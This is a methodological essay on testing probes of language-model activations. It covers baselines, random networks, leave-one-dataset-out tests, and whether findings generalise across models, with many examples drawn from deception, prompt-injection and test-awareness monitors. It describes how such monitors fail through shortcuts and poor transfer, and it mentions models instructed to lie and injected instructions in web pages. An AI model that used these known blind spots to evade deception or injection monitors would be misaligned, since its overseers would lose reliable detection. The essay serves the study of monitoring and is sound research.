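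In a study of deception, the researcher could give each prompt template a random label. If the probe learns those labels almost as well as the real ones, it may be recognising templates rather than deception. This control is only useful when the same templates appear in training and testing. If cross-validation is grouped by template, the probe can't use memorised labels, so the control score should fall to chance.

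### Random directions, surface features and text

Comparing a probe with random directions shows whether almost any direction in the layer would separate the classes. The AUROCs of a vector and its opposite always add up to 1, so if both are equally likely to be drawn, the average AUROC of random directions must be 0.5. The researcher should therefore report a high percentile of the random directions' AUROCs, such as the 95th. Even that is a weak baseline for a trained probe, because the random directions weren't fitted to the data, so a direction fitted to shuffled labels is a fairer comparison.

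Nguyen and colleagues compared their direction for telling tests from real use with random directions and two surface features. The direction had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length alone and 0.598 for the number of special characters. They chose the layer from 80 candidates on the same dataset and tested random directions only at that layer, so the comparison doesn't account for the search. But a search over 80 related layers is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

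Surface features are harder to rule out, because several weak predictors can combine into a stronger one. If scores are bell-shaped and the features independent, 13 features with an AUROC of 0.60 each would reach about 0.82 combined. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting. Their two baselines show that neither length nor special characters alone explains the result, but a combination of formatting cues still could.

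A classifier trained on the text can use all such cues at once. It should have the same training examples, folds and tuning as the probe. A model computes its activations on a prompt from the prompt alone, so an ideal text classifier would never do worse than a probe on those activations. If the probe does better, the property was easier to extract from the activations than it was for that classifier to extract from the text. Researchers should therefore use the strongest baseline they can, such as a smaller language model given only the prompt. If the probe only matches the baseline, it may still work as a monitor that adds little compute, because the model computes the activations anyway, but the study has no evidence that the activations reveal more than the text does.

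### Networks with random weights

A randomised network is a stricter baseline than chance because it preserves much of its input. Even with random weights, each word gets its own vector. The average of these vectors over a film review still carries information about the words in it, so a probe can learn which patterns in the average go with bad reviews, even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

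*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this into a test. The researcher keeps the architecture, draws new random weights $B$ times, and runs the same analysis on each network. The p-value comes from the permutation formula, with scores from random networks in place of scores from shuffled labels. The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, using ten-fold cross-validation. Each task uses 100 random networks, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or 0.0099.

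The sentiment experiment used 1,000 sentences from film reviews and a linear probe on the average activation at each layer of BERT. The probe beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but its results on the trained network were not statistically distinguishable from its results on random networks at any layer. The trained network's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers, so those layers may contain something extra that the test could not confirm.

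The paper trained part-of-speech probes on individual words from 500 sentences. Accuracy peaked in BERT's middle layers, as in earlier work, and only those layers scored significantly above the random networks. Their margin over the random networks was much smaller than their margin over guessing the most common label.

The third experiment revisits a claim that language models contain a map of the world. The paper averaged the activations of Pythia-160m over the tokens of each place name and trained a regression to predict latitude and longitude. Here the comparison networks kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the layers above. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in the coordinates that the regression explains. It was already about 0.45 from the embeddings alone. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced it to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the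 trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers the gap was about 25 standard deviations of the random networks' scores. Training almost certainly added some spatial structure, but a gap of many standard deviations can still be small if the random networks all score about the same.

This test measures how much the trained network adds, so a probe can fail it even when the information is present. The paper warns of this for the part-of-speech results, because much of the information is already available in the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A probe for deception could likewise fail the test and still detect deception from the prompts' wording.

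The choice of what to randomise therefore has to match the claim. Randomising all the weights tests the effect of all training, while keeping the trained embeddings isolates the effect of training the layers above. The paper also suggests partly trained networks and random rotations of the activations. A rotation would be useless as a baseline for a linear probe with the usual squared penalty, since the probe can rotate its weights to match and get exactly the same score. It makes more sense for claims about individual neurons.

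### Decodable, computed and used

Researchers often go from claiming that a probe can read a property to claiming that the model computes it, and then that the model uses it. Each claim needs different evidence, and even the first requires checking which property the probe reads. Suppose a model gives 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, and believes that 80 of the correct ones and 20 of the wrong ones are correct. A probe that reads only this belief would classify 160 of the 200 answers correctly. It would look like an 80% accurate detector of correctness and could pass every baseline above, but it would be wrong on all 40 answers where the model's belief is mistaken.

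Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, looked for this problem in four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, kept one correct and one wrong answer where both occurred, and asked the model whether each was correct. Lu recorded the activations at the end of each answer, before asking the model to judge it, and kept only the pairs that it judged confidently. The informative cases were correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

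Lu built a direction from the difference between correct and wrong answers, without using the model's judgements. He trained it on mathematics and tested it on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the direction tended to score wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected, with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874 for this ordering. Its AUROC for detecting correctness on the same answers was therefore between 0.126 and 0.433, which is worse than guessing.

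He then separated the two properties. For self-judgement, he measured the difference it makes among correct answers and among wrong ones, then averaged the two. He did the same for correctness. The self-judgement direction worked across subjects in all eight cases, with an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928, while the correctness direction scored below 0.5 in all eight. The self-judgement result held up against shuffled labels and random directions, and after adjusting for answer length and likelihood. The conflict cases were deliberately selected, so they don't show how often a correctness probe would fail in ordinary use. Lu also tested only differences of means, and a more flexible probe might find correctness where his direction did not.

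To claim that a model computes a property, a researcher has to show that the model's layers add to what was available in the input. In the part-of-speech experiment, a probe could decode the information well outside BERT's middle layers, but only the middle layers showed evidence that the trained network had made it easier to decode.

A high probe score is also poor evidence that a model uses the information. In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained probes on 32 open models to recover the grammatical structure of sentences. They then measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair, using tests such as subject-verb agreement. If the models relied on the structure the probes recovered, those with higher probe scores should have made fewer grammatical errors.

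Agarwal and colleagues found no significant overall relation between probe accuracy and grammatical performance for any of their three probes. The results imply a correlation of about 0.28 for one probe (p = 0.117) and zero for another. They conclude that probe accuracy doesn't predict grammatical performance at all, which is too strong for 32 models. A correlation of 0.28 has a 95% interval from about −0.07 to 0.57, and the true uncertainty is larger because several models come from the same families. But comparisons within models also suggest a weak link. On three of four difficult test sets, for most models, there were roughly 40 to 60% of cases where either the probe found the relevant grammatical connection but the model failed on the same sentence, or the reverse, which is about as often as two coin tosses differ.

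Two of the probes did predict performance on one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement of words like "himself" with their antecedents, even after a correction for multiple tests. But Agarwal and colleagues trained a control probe to recover similarities between word meanings, and its score predicted performance on irregular word forms. A model with better activations in general may do well on both the probes and the grammar tests, whether or not it uses the structure a probe finds.

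Steering and ablation can test whether a model uses a signal, but a null result may mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Setting one unit to 0 never changes the output, because the other still carries the input. A researcher who only removes signals would conclude that the unit does nothing, but setting it to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output.

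## Testing the probe on data from other sources

Each baseline in the previous section rules out an explanation the researcher has already thought of. A dataset may also contain cues that nobody noticed, such as a habit of the person or model that wrote the deceptive examples. If a cue runs through the whole dataset, a probe can rely on it in every fold and score well in cross-validation. To expose the cue, the researcher needs data in which it is missing or appears with the opposite label, and the obvious place to look is a dataset that someone else built.

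### When format predicts the label

Suppose a researcher takes her deceptive examples from role-play scripts and her honest ones from plain questions and answers. Of the two relevant numbers in the activations, the first is 1 for a script and 0 for plain text, and the second is 1 for deception and 0 for honesty. The two numbers always match in her dataset, A, so a probe can classify every example correctly using either one. Suppose training produces a weight of 3 for format and 1 for deception, and she sets the threshold at 2.

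She then tests the probe on two other datasets. Dataset B has equal numbers of scripts and plain texts in each class. In dataset C, the deceptive examples are plain texts and the honest ones are scripts.

| Example | Probe score | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive script | 4 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Deceptive plain text | 1 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Honest script | 3 | 0% | 25% | 50% |
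| Honest plain text | 0 | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| **Accuracy** | | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| **AUROC** | | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 |

Cross-validation on A can't reveal the problem, because format predicts the label just as well in the test folds as in the training folds. Grouping the examples or choosing the layer by nested cross-validation makes no difference, and the probe will still score well above one trained on shuffled labels. Collecting more examples from A doesn't help either. If the probe is right on 100 examples out of 100, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its accuracy is 97%. With 10,000 out of 10,000, the limit is 99.97%. Both limits are valid for further examples from A, but the accuracy on B is still 50%.

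Real datasets contain cues like this. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found that position in the conversation and text length alone, without any activations, gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation. When they removed the injections, ordinary probes still flagged 41 to 80% of the conversations, depending on the model. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* judged four of seven public compliance benchmarks unsuitable for testing a probe because a classifier that only counts words did so well on them. On one benchmark, that classifier scored 0.982, while the activation direction scored 0.784.

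A cue can also come from the way researchers produce the behaviour. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, asked Gemma 3 models factual questions with an instruction to answer either honestly or falsely. In 29 to 41% of the examples labelled deceptive, the model gave the correct answer anyway. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on the deceptive examples where the model answered falsely and 0.999 on those where it answered correctly. The probe was evidently detecting the instruction, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than the falsehood of the answer. Such a probe might be useful for monitoring intent, but the label "deceptive" suggests that the model also gave a false answer.

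### Leaving out one dataset at a time

With several datasets on the same property, a researcher can run a *leave-one-dataset-out test*:

1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Choose the layer, penalty and threshold using only the others.
3. Train the probe on the others and score it once on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has had its turn.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran this test on probes that detect malicious prompts. He used 18 public datasets with 105,000 examples and merged two that had identical system prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B, logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. The official test sets for six of the datasets gave 0.997, so an official split doesn't reveal the drop if both halves come from the same source. Across four models from three families, the drop ranged from 8.0 to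 16.5 points.

Eleven of the 17 datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these datasets is enough to know the label. A separate classifier identified the right dataset for 96.6% of examples. Accuracy also fell by 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mix of both classes, so one-class datasets don't fully explain the drop.

To find the features responsible, Fomin refitted the classifier with each dataset left out and compared the weights. If a feature's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.1 when a collection of emails is left out, its apparent usefulness depended on those emails. By this measure, 28 to 44% of the most important sparse-autoencoder features were shortcuts. This may be an overestimate, because weight can shift between correlated features from one fit to the next even when all of them track the attack.

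In a larger test of the same kind, accuracy depended heavily on which dataset was left out. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) tested five types of probe on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 29 datasets with 168,440 examples. Accuracy was above 99% in cross-validation and 78 to 82% on the datasets left out. Every probe was right at least 94% of the time on SafeGuard, a mixture of attacks and harmless prompts, but less than 3% of the time on APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations involving software tools. Each probe flagged nearly all of the APIGen-MT conversations as attacks.

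The standard deviation of accuracy across the left-out datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, depending on the probe. David and colleagues contrast this with 0.01 across the folds of ordinary cross-validation, but that figure appears to be the standard deviation of AUROC, in percentage points. AUROC allows a fairer comparison, with a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.16 across the seven datasets that contain both classes and about 0.0001 across folds. The spread across folds therefore doesn't indicate how much a probe's performance will vary on new sources.

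Part of the spread in accuracy comes from keeping the threshold at 0.5 throughout. A probe can rank the examples in a new dataset well and still put nearly all of them on one side of the threshold. One of the five probes had a mean AUROC of 0.844 when calculated separately for each dataset, but only 0.747 when calculated on the pooled scores. The pooled figure is lower because a score of 0.7 could be high in one dataset and low in another. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports the same problem, with false alarm rates rising to between 77% and 94% when the threshold was carried over from other data. The paper recommends setting a new threshold for each domain, which requires labelled examples that a team may not have.

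The pattern extends beyond safety. In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes on seven models to grade the language level of 6,049 learner essays from nine collections in seven languages. They measured agreement with the official grades on a scale where 0 is chance, 1 is perfect and larger errors count more. The probes averaged 0.587 on essays from the collections used in training and 0.379 on collections left out. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' advantage over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

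However, five of the seven languages appear in only one collection. Leaving out the Estonian essays, for example, removes all the Estonian from the training data, so the probe is tested on a new language, new topics and new graders at once. The collections also cover different ranges of grades. Only 2 of the 806 Italian essays are above the lower intermediate level, and agreement on this scale tends to be lower when nearly all the grades are similar. Some of the drop may therefore be unrelated to what the probes learned.

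Testing a probe on a dataset left out of its training can't expose a cue that all the datasets share. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) trained a probe to tell whether a moral question was framed in terms of rules or consequences. When each of four sources was left out in turn, accuracy averaged 0.967 on three of them, but the probe failed on the fourth, where both kinds of question open with nearly the same words. On questions rewritten to remove the usual phrasing, its accuracy was 0.594, while a simple search for the remaining keywords scored 0.750. The reported accuracies on the rewritten questions are all multiples of 1/32, so there may have been as few as 32 questions. If so, 0.594 would be 19 correct answers, which is not clearly better than guessing.

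### Deception probes on other kinds of deception

Deception takes many forms, so a single dataset is an especially poor guide to a deception probe. Besides the questions with instructions to lie, Kumar built a dataset of role-play and one of cases from the MASK benchmark in which the model's answer contradicts its own estimated belief. He trained a probe on each and tested it on all three, in Gemma 3 models of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. These are the AUROCs for the largest model:

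| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.460 | 0.147 |
| Role-play | 0.774 | 1.000 | 0.222 |
| Contradicted beliefs | 0.402 | 0.502 | 1.000 |

When probes were trained and tested on the same dataset, no score in any model was below 0.98. When they were tested on a different dataset, the 24 scores ranged from 0.147 to 0.874 and averaged 0.52, and 11 were below 0.5. Kumar gives 95% intervals for the probes trained and tested on instructed lies, such as 0.996 to 1.000, but none for the transfer results. The reported intervals are therefore of little use for predicting how a probe would do on data from another source.

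Reversing the scores of the probe with an AUROC of 0.147 would give 0.853, but a researcher would need labelled examples from the new dataset to know to reverse them. She couldn't rely on results from other models instead, because the same transfer, from instructed lies to contradicted beliefs, scored 0.753 without reversal in the 12-billion-parameter model.

Kumar checked whether the probes failed because the best layer differs between datasets. In the two larger models, he retrained each probe at the layer that suited the target dataset, and the averages were still only 0.663 and 0.574. He reports averages of 0.711 and 0.602 before retraining, but his own transfer results average 0.575 and 0.418. The check supports the conclusion that changing layers doesn't fix the probes, though the size of the loss is uncertain.

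In simpler tasks, the choice of layer can matter a great deal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate true from false statements. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on plain statements, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers. A researcher who picks the earliest layer with the best cross-validated score, as Bajwa and Poesio did, could pick a layer that fails on negated statements. Scoring each layer on a second dataset would avoid this, as long as a third is kept for the final test.

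How much a probe's score drops seems to depend on how different the new data are from its training data. Bajwa and Poesio, whose deception probes did poorly on role-play, found the same pattern in two other behaviours. Their best probe for sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user's false belief, fell from 0.976 to 0.879 when the topic changed to arithmetic but the template stayed the same. When they trained probes for high-stakes situations on synthetic prompts and tested them on real conversations, every probe's score fell by between 0.20 and 0.28.

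Probes can transfer to role-play, however. Bajwa and Poesio cite an earlier probe, trained in much the same way on a 70-billion-parameter Llama, that scored 0.964 on the role-play data, compared with 0.706 for theirs. They suggest that larger models represent deception more clearly. But transfer was no better in Kumar's largest model than in his smallest, so size alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

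### Narrow probes and broader training data

Some researchers think these results are evidence against general-purpose detectors rather than against probes. A company worried about one kind of deception could train a probe for only that kind. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested this idea on Gemma 2 9B with ten deception datasets. They trained each probe on plain facts preceded by an honest or a dishonest instruction, and wrote different instructions for 16 types of deception, such as concealment, bluffing and lying under pressure.

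A probe with a generic instruction had a mean AUROC of 0.689. The best single probe, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. Picking the best of the 16 targeted probes for each dataset gave a mean of 0.797. The largest gain was on a dataset of lies told under pressure, where the generic probe scored 0.374 and the probe for that type of lie scored 0.697.

The figure of 0.797 is too optimistic, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each winner on the same data they used to score it. They also point out that on each of the ten datasets, at least one targeted probe beat the generic one. If all 17 probes were interchangeable, the probability of this would still be (16/17)¹⁰, or about 54%. Two other checks are better evidence. The probe that scored best on one half of a dataset also scored best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On synthetic data for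 each type of deception, the matching probe beat the generic one in 12 of 16 cases, though it ranked among the top three in only 8.

The case for narrow probes is therefore reasonable, but knowing the type of deception helps less than having training data from the same source as the evaluation data. For nine of the ten evaluation datasets, probes trained on part of the dataset scored at least 0.993 on the rest. Shared cues may have raised these scores too, so the scores are an upper limit on what a narrow probe could achieve.

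*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* also recommends training on the kind of data that the probe will monitor. Its direction kept some accuracy when the researchers left out one dataset, but when they left out all the safety data or all the compliance data, it fell to about chance on the missing kind (0.55 and 0.48). The essential test for a narrow probe is therefore on new examples from its intended use, such as next month's traffic. A researcher who reports only that test should name the use in the claim.

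Some probes transfer without special effort. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model's reasoning would reach the right answer. When trained on school-level mathematics problems, the probe worked nearly as well on olympiad problems as one trained on those. The loss was slightly larger in the other direction, but the probe beat every baseline in both. Two mathematics datasets probably have more in common than two kinds of deception, but the result shows that a large loss on new data isn't inevitable.

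Broader training data can also help. Kale and Vishwanath added harmless conversations that resembled the attacks to the training data, including the attack conversations with the injection removed. False alarms on injection-free conversations fell from 41–80% to 4–27%, and those on harmless text formatted like an injection fell from 92–98% to 3–16%. False alarms stayed low in applications that the probe hadn't trained on, but the share of attacks it caught varied with the model and the threshold. The extra data also improved a text-only filter.

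Training on more varied text accounts for a small part of the improvement Kumar reports. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on neutral text averaged 0.485 when the model answered in styles such as slang or sarcasm. After he added four other styles to the training data, a new probe averaged 0.983 on styles it hadn't trained on. But he had also switched to a different layer, where a probe trained only on neutral text averaged 0.921, so the extra styles added about 0.06. The examples in those styles also used the same instructions to lie, so the test doesn't show that the probe would work on another kind of deception.

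Pooling many datasets does not guarantee success either. The probes in *Latent Undertow* were trained on 28 datasets at a time and still failed badly on some of those left out. Fomin tried several standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight and removing the directions that identify a dataset, but none closed the gap. Kale and Vishwanath's additions may have worked better because they targeted a known shortcut.

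### Reporting a spread over a few datasets

A leave-one-dataset-out test on ten datasets has a sample of ten, even if it contains 100,000 examples. If $K$ datasets have a mean AUROC of $\bar{A}$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the 95% interval for the average over similar datasets is

$$\bar{A} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{K}}$$

and the range that should contain the score on one new dataset is

$$\bar{A} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{K}}$$

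The multiplier $t$ replaces the usual 1.96 because $s$ is estimated from only a few numbers. It is 2.78 for five datasets and 2.26 for ten. Both formulas assume that the distribution of scores across datasets is roughly bell-shaped.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports results for eleven datasets, from 0.549 on legal questions to 0.917 on medical ones, with a mean of 0.728 and a standard deviation of 0.095. With $t$ = 2.23, the interval for the average runs from 0.66 to 0.79, and the range for a new dataset runs from 0.51 to 0.95. The second range is the relevant one for a company with a twelfth dataset, and it includes the scores of both a useless probe and an excellent one.

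A comparison with a baseline also needs an interval, calculated from the difference on each dataset. The word-counting classifier and the activation direction both averaged 0.728 on the eleven datasets, which the paper calls an exact match. But the activation direction scored 0.26 higher on one dataset and 0.32 lower on another, and it scored higher on five of the eleven. The average difference is zero, with an interval of about ±0.10, so either method could be noticeably better on datasets of this kind.

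With five datasets, the standard deviation of AUROC across datasets is itself uncertain. An observed value of 0.10 is compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.06 to 0.29, and with ten datasets the range is still 0.07 to 0.18. The observed standard deviation also includes noise from the limited number of examples in each dataset. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.05, an observed standard deviation of 0.10 implies a true one of about √(0.10² − 0.05²), or 0.087.

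A researcher with so few datasets should therefore report every score, with the number of examples and the share of positives, before giving any average. The lowest score is worth mentioning in the text. If the next dataset is comparable to the $K$ already tested, it has a $1/(K+1)$ chance of scoring below all of them, which is one in six for five datasets and one in eleven for ten.

Datasets can be related, just as prompts can. The eleven compliance and safety datasets include three from one collection of professional questions and two versions of another, so the effective number is below eleven and the intervals above are somewhat too narrow. When one version is the test set, the other remains in the training data, so the probe isn't really being tested on a new source. Leaving out related datasets together gives fewer results, but they better measure how the probe performs on new sources.

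## What a study of one model can support

A researcher who tests a probe on ten datasets from ten sources still has a sample of one model if every activation came from that model. One model is enough for some claims, but others require more models, no matter how many prompts or datasets the researcher uses.

### Claims that need only one model

A study of one model can show that a signal exists. If a probe detects deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, works on new sources and beats the baselines, then at least one language model carries a readable signal of deception, which refutes the claim that none do. A study of one model can also refute a claim about all models. If someone asserts that every chat model represents whether it is being tested, a model without that signal is a counterexample. Showing that the signal is absent takes more work, because the researcher needs a positive control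 to show that her probe would have found it if it were there.

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) accept existence proofs even from closed models, whose users see only text. They require open weights for claims about internal mechanisms, but consider them only sometimes enough, because explaining where a mechanism came from may also require the training data or code.

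A study of one model can show that an ability exists, even if other models lack it. Lindsey found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 met four criteria for introspection (roughly, reporting correctly on their own internal states) in about 20% of trials at the best settings. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that this finding did not replicate in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. If both results are right, some models, but not all, are capable of this kind of introspection.

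One model is also enough when that model matters in itself, for example because a company wants to monitor it. The claim should then name the exact version, because versions can perform differently. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between versions over three months in 2023.

### The arithmetic for one model and for a few

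To estimate how much a score varies between models, a researcher averages the squared deviations from the mean, dividing by the number of models minus one:

$$s^2 = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k}(x_j-\bar{x})^2$$

With only one model, the sum of squared deviations and $k-1$, where $k$ is the number of models, are both zero, so the sample variance across models is undefined. The confidence interval in a single-model study reflects variation from sampling prompts, and perhaps datasets, but not from sampling models. In Kumar's study, transfer from instructed lies to contradicted beliefs worked fairly well in one Gemma model but was almost reversed in a larger one, so separate studies of the two models would have reached opposite conclusions.

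With two models, researchers can calculate a variance, but it is hardly useful. If a probe has AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 in two models, the standard deviation is 0.071, and the 95% interval for the average over similar models is 0.75 ± 0.64, which runs from 0.11 to beyond the maximum possible AUROC of 1.

A researcher with one model can instead estimate the variation between models from earlier work. Suppose studies of a similar signal found a standard deviation of 0.05 between models, and her own model has an AUROC of 0.80 with a standard error of 0.03. Her model and the next one may each differ from the average, so the error in predicting the next model's AUROC is √(0.03² + 0.05² + 0.05²), or 0.077. The 95% range runs from about 0.65 to 0.95, and its accuracy depends on how well the earlier standard deviation applies to her signal.

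It takes less data to ask how many models have the signal at all. Suppose she draws $k$ models at random from some population, having decided what counts as having the signal, such as an AUROC of at least 0.7 on data from a new source. If a share $q$ of models lack the signal, the probability that all $k$ have it is $(1-q)^k$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

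$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/k}$$

| Models tested, all with the signal | Share of models that may still lack it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Even if all ten models tested have the signal, as many as a quarter of all models could still lack it. If one of the ten lacks it, that upper bound rises to 39%.

These bounds assume that the test never gives a false positive. If it gives one for 5% of models without the signal, each bound must be divided by 0.95. For a single model, the bound then becomes 100%, so one result that just reaches p = 0.05 is compatible with no model having the signal. Stricter cut-offs make this correction negligible.

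### Why released models are not a random draw

Researchers do not choose language models at random. Trott (2025) points out in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that the available models reflect particular research and commercial interests, and that few developers set out to cover the range of possible models. Researchers narrow the choice further to models with open weights that fit on their hardware.

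This selection could bias the result in either direction. Developers copy each other's architectures and train on much of the same web text, so ten popular open models may agree more than ten random ones would. But a signal that is rare in small open models could be common in the large closed ones that outsiders can't examine. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that findings in GPT-4 don't automatically carry over to LLaMA or Claude, because differences in architecture and training can make the models work differently. The bounds in the table therefore describe an ideal case, and the true uncertainty is larger by an unknown amount.

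Fine-tuned variants of one base model are a more extreme case. Suppose a probe's AUROC varies with a standard deviation of 0.10 between base models and 0.03 between variants of the same base. If a researcher uses the result from one variant to estimate the average over base models, the standard error is √(0.10² + 0.03²), or 0.104. Averaging ten variants only reduces it to √(0.10² + 0.03²/10), or 0.100. A researcher who treats the ten as independent models will calculate 0.03/√10, or 0.009, which is less than a tenth of the true standard error. By the design-effect formula, the ten variants are equivalent to 1.08 independent models.

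The bound for $k$ models fails in the same way. If half of all base models have a signal and every variant inherits it, ten variants of one randomly chosen base will all have it half the time, while ten separately chosen base models will all have it only about once in a thousand draws. When variants always inherit the signal, ten variants of one base count as one model and the bound stays at 95%.

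Variants of one model help show whether a signal survives fine-tuning. According to the post on introspection, Lindsey found weaker results in versions of Claude trained only to be helpful, and scores at or below zero in pretrained models with no further training. This suggests post-training matters for introspection, though it is weak evidence about another developer's models. If a company only wants to monitor products built on one Llama model, variants of that model are the right population to sample.

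### Trott's theory of what can generalise

Trott, a cognitive scientist, uses *model instance* to mean a system with a particular architecture, initial parameters and training dataset, so retraining with a new seed produces a new instance. Interpretability researchers study a few instances and usually want to learn about others, but they lack a *reference class*, the population that those instances are supposed to represent. A circuit (a set of components that together perform a task) found in GPT-2 might be typical of retrained copies of GPT-2, of transformers of that size, or of language models in general. Size, depth, training data and initial parameters all affect what a model learns, but Trott finds no clear principles for choosing a representative sample.

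It is also unclear when two models have the same mechanism. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (2025), a blog post on the theory, Trott imagines finding two attention heads in layer 4 of Pythia-14M that link adjectives to their nouns. Attention heads are the units in each layer that move information between tokens. Their numbering within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect heads with the same numbers to do this job after retraining. Neuroscientists can't match brains cell by cell either, so they compare cells by features such as function and connections. Trott proposes five such *axes of correspondence* for language models. The last column of this table applies them to a deception signal.

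| Axis | What corresponds across models | A test for a deception signal |
|---|---|---|
| Function | What the component does | Does ablating the direction change lying in the same way? |
| Development | When it appears in training | Does the signal become readable after a similar number of training tokens? |
| Position | Which layer it is in, or how deep relative to the whole | Is the signal clearest at a similar depth? |
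| Relation | How it interacts with other components | Do similar components produce the signal and respond to it? |
| Configuration | Its place or shape in the space of weights or activations | Does the direction form similar angles with those for truth and refusal? |

Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which two mechanisms must match to count as the same. The other axes can strengthen the case that they are the same, or describe how they differ. A high AUROC in two models doesn't establish even a shared function, because a probe can decode information that a model never uses.

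Trott's best example of a finding that generalises is the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and helps predict that the token that followed it will come next. Induction heads appear in models of various sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and they work together with heads that attend to the previous token. Trott suggests that they generalise well partly because they operate on tokens, the units a model works with, and directly help predict the next one. Deception and awareness of testing are human concepts with a looser connection to next-token prediction, so the success of induction heads is weak evidence that signals for these concepts will generalise. Even for previous-token heads, Trott found that retrained Pythia models were more consistent in when the heads appeared than in where.

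Configuration is harder to compare, because the coordinates of activation space differ between training runs. McCann (2026) reports in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that small transformers trained separately compute the same function in coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation. A direction copied number by number from one model to another would then be meaningless. McCann fits a rotation for each pair of models on one batch of activations and reports that steering vectors then transfer without retraining. The largest model named in the title has only 70 million parameters, so the result may not hold for current models. In a more formal treatment, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for two models to share an interpretation, based on how similar their representations are.

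Trott also co-wrote the 2026 paper on open models with Michaelov. They add advice on access to weights and note that several training runs with different seeds can support stronger inferences, but they don't revise the five axes or supply the missing reference class.

### Objections to the theory

Some researchers may only want to understand particular systems. Trott agrees that they needn't worry about whether their findings generalise, but he thinks the field as a whole aims for general findings, such as circuits that recur across models. He quotes Chris Olah and colleagues, who wrote in 2020 that if circuits were mostly not universal, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and "hope they stop changing every year". His argument applies better to the field than to a single study. For example, a company that trains a probe to monitor one model doesn't need a theory of other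 models until it replaces that model.

Automation might also make generalisation unnecessary, because if software could quickly find the circuits in any new model, nobody would have to guess from old ones. Trott replies that a theory of what makes models alike would still mark scientific progress, and that researchers would need its vocabulary to make sense of so many results. In replying this way, Trott largely concedes that generalisation would no longer be needed in practice. But automation would help less with probes, because fitting a probe is already quick and the hard part is getting reliable examples of deception. A developer deciding today how to monitor next year's model also has to rely on expectations about a model that doesn't exist yet.

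A more practical complaint is that researchers can't study most of these questions because most developers release neither several seeds nor training checkpoints. Trott answers that a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate. He also points to exceptions, including Pythia and OLMo 2, and notes that a study of position doesn't need checkpoints. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) urges caution about specialised models too. For example, it warns against treating a circuit in a model trained on data about a disease as a definitive account of the disease until the circuit has appeared in models with other random starts.

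### Do models converge on the same representations?

Researchers could learn much more about other models from studying one if all capable models ended up with similar internal representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models' representations are becoming more alike. They argue that images and text are both products of the same underlying world, and that networks trained on either converge towards a shared statistical model of it. One of their reasons is that fewer representations can support many tasks than can support a few, so training on more tasks narrows the options. Another is that larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if one exists.

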